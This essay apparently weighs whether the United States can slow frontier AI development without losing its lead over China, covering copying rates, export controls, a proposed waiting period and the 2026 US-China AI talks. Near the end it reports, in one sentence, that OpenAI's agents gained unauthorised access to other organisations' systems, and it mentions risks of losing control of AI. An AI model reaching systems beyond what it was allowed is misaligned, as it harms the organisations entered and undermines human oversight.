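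| How the follower progresses | After a year at half speed | After a year's complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only by its own work (a = 14, k = 0) | US leads by 1 point | US is behind by 6 |
| By both (a = 6, k = 1) | US leads by 3.6 | US is behind by 0.9 |
| Only by copying (a = 0, k = 1.75) | US leads by 4.7 | US leads by 1.4 |

The United States loses ground in every row. A slowdown still shrinks the lead over a rival that advances by copying, but such a rival will find it much harder to overtake, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

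Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If this is true, those entities think copying is worth a large effort. But the White House has an interest in the matter, and its accusation doesn't establish how much of China's progress came from theft.

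The lag has also stayed fairly stable, at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while the leading models improved quickly. One would expect this if Chinese developers were copying, but also if developers in both countries were working independently with similar methods and growing budgets.

Some of the evidence points to substantial independent ability. Z.ai matched GPT-5.4 in 3.4 months, a short time to build a large model, so much of the work had probably begun before GPT-5.4 came out. Z.ai could still have used GPT-5.4's outputs in the last stages of training.

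American developers restrict their models' most dangerous cyber abilities, so followers have fewer outputs to copy. Open-weight models are further behind on cyber tasks than on average, as expected under the copying theory. However, they are just as far behind on furniture assembly, which nobody restricts. A long American slowdown would provide the best evidence on the theory, but the pauses of 2026 were too short.

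If copying does matter, a developer can lose less of its lead by delaying a release than by delaying training, because rivals can't copy a product they can't see. But training in secret makes it harder for rivals to trust that the developer has slowed down, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh find with hidden progress.

### Chips as a way to keep the lead

Export controls can protect a lead without requiring the leader to hurry. Training and running frontier models take very large numbers of advanced chips, so the United States can slow Chinese developers by limiting the chips they can buy or rent.

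In the test, controls increase the chance that a developer still leads after slowing. With the first set of numbers, if slowing reduced the American chance of leading from 50% to 20%, total risk would rise from 25% to 26%, so slowing would be a mistake. If controls raised those chances to 60% at full speed and 40% after slowing, total risk would be 24% at full speed and 22% after slowing. In this example, controls alone lower the risk by one point and controls combined with a slowdown lower it by three, so most of the benefit comes from using the extra lead for safety.

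In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round American export controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Until then, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

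National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and some other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. By comparison, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

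The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could presumably rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to work closely together, but less so for running many copies of a finished model.

China can still buy the H200 itself under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right about both, controls can preserve a lead for some years, but they also give China a reason to end its dependence on American chips. They may also make cooperation harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen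 even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the new rule was announced.

### Keeping the lead, with and without a slowdown

The Trump administration wants to keep the lead and refuses to give up any of it by slowing down. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.) Bessent argues that American developers must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

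Bessent's point supports having better cyber defences than attackers, but it doesn't show that the United States would lose that advantage by slowing down for a few weeks. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the United States has some time to spare. The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with the idea that every month counts. Rendall and colleagues cite its repeated loosening of export controls, including permission to sell H200s, as evidence that the government hasn't consistently tried to race. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has since suggested that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

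Amodei's plan would slow American developers down but keep export controls to protect their lead over China. This is more coherent than opposing every slowdown because of competition from China, since it requires working out how much of the lead the United States can safely give up.

However, the lead would not last long under Amodei's own proposals. In the earlier example, a 60-day waiting period makes each new model arrive 30 days later if AI doubles the speed of research. After four generations of models, about a year's work, American developers would be 120 days behind where they would have been without the wait. That delay would use up a four-month lead if Chinese developers kept their present speed. So his plan can work for longer than about a year only if export controls widen the gap, Chinese developers depend on copying, or China agrees to slow down as well.

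### The case against a national race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest. They think it would greatly increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed, while winning would be worth less than supporters believe. The main reason to race is to prevent an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, but they think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could also prevent this at much lower risk. Both later wrote *Triple Risk* with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

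The later paper lists three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, and both countries could lose control of AI.

War could start in several ways. Faster automation would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can't measure AI as easily as they can count missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. A state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before the rival gained a permanent advantage. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes attacking data centres extremely dangerous.

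They also reply to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to spend extra time on alignment, then oversee an international safety regime. They think this assumes that China would not attack first, that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the current administration would.

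This is a strong reply to a plan for winning superintelligence outright. It is weaker against Amodei's more modest plan, since a country can use a few months of its lead for security and alignment without disarming anyone. But Amodei's plan needs a government to require developers to use the lead for safety, and the current government has said it won't.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or public behaviour that suggests China is trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race was created and spread almost entirely by people associated with the United States, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. If American leaders act on this story, they could push China into racing.

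Americans have been wrong about a race with a rival power before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, politicians including John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", and some intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead. American AI companies also lead in public rankings today, so anyone who says that a short slowdown would hand China the lead should support the claim with evidence about the size of that lead.

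The missile gap doesn't prove that fears about China are false. Chinese companies are only months behind, and a company can overtake a leader that stops for long enough, even if its government has no plan to build superintelligence. China's intentions matter more for predicting whether it would slow down in response to American restraint, and we can't tell that from the rankings.

Rendall and colleagues also don't propose that the United States simply stop. They accept that a ban on superintelligence would be hard to verify, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build it with ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which one country can do alone and then share, because no state wants its rival to lose control of AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment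 methods similarly would reduce R while preserving most of the United States' lead, as long as the methods didn't also make Chinese models more capable.

### Where the talks with China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would start talks on AI. The first round took place in September as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

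On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the talks to lead to the two governments sharing methods for testing advanced models and alerting each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

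When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the incident channel was still only an agreement in principle, and its scope was unclear. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

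The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the China-US AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share. He suggested including cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. OpenAI's agents gained such access to other organisations' systems this year. The federal law that Amodei wants would establish the reporting requirement in the United States.

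Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But neither country would learn from it how fast the other was developing its next model, so it couldn't support a joint slowdown. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.
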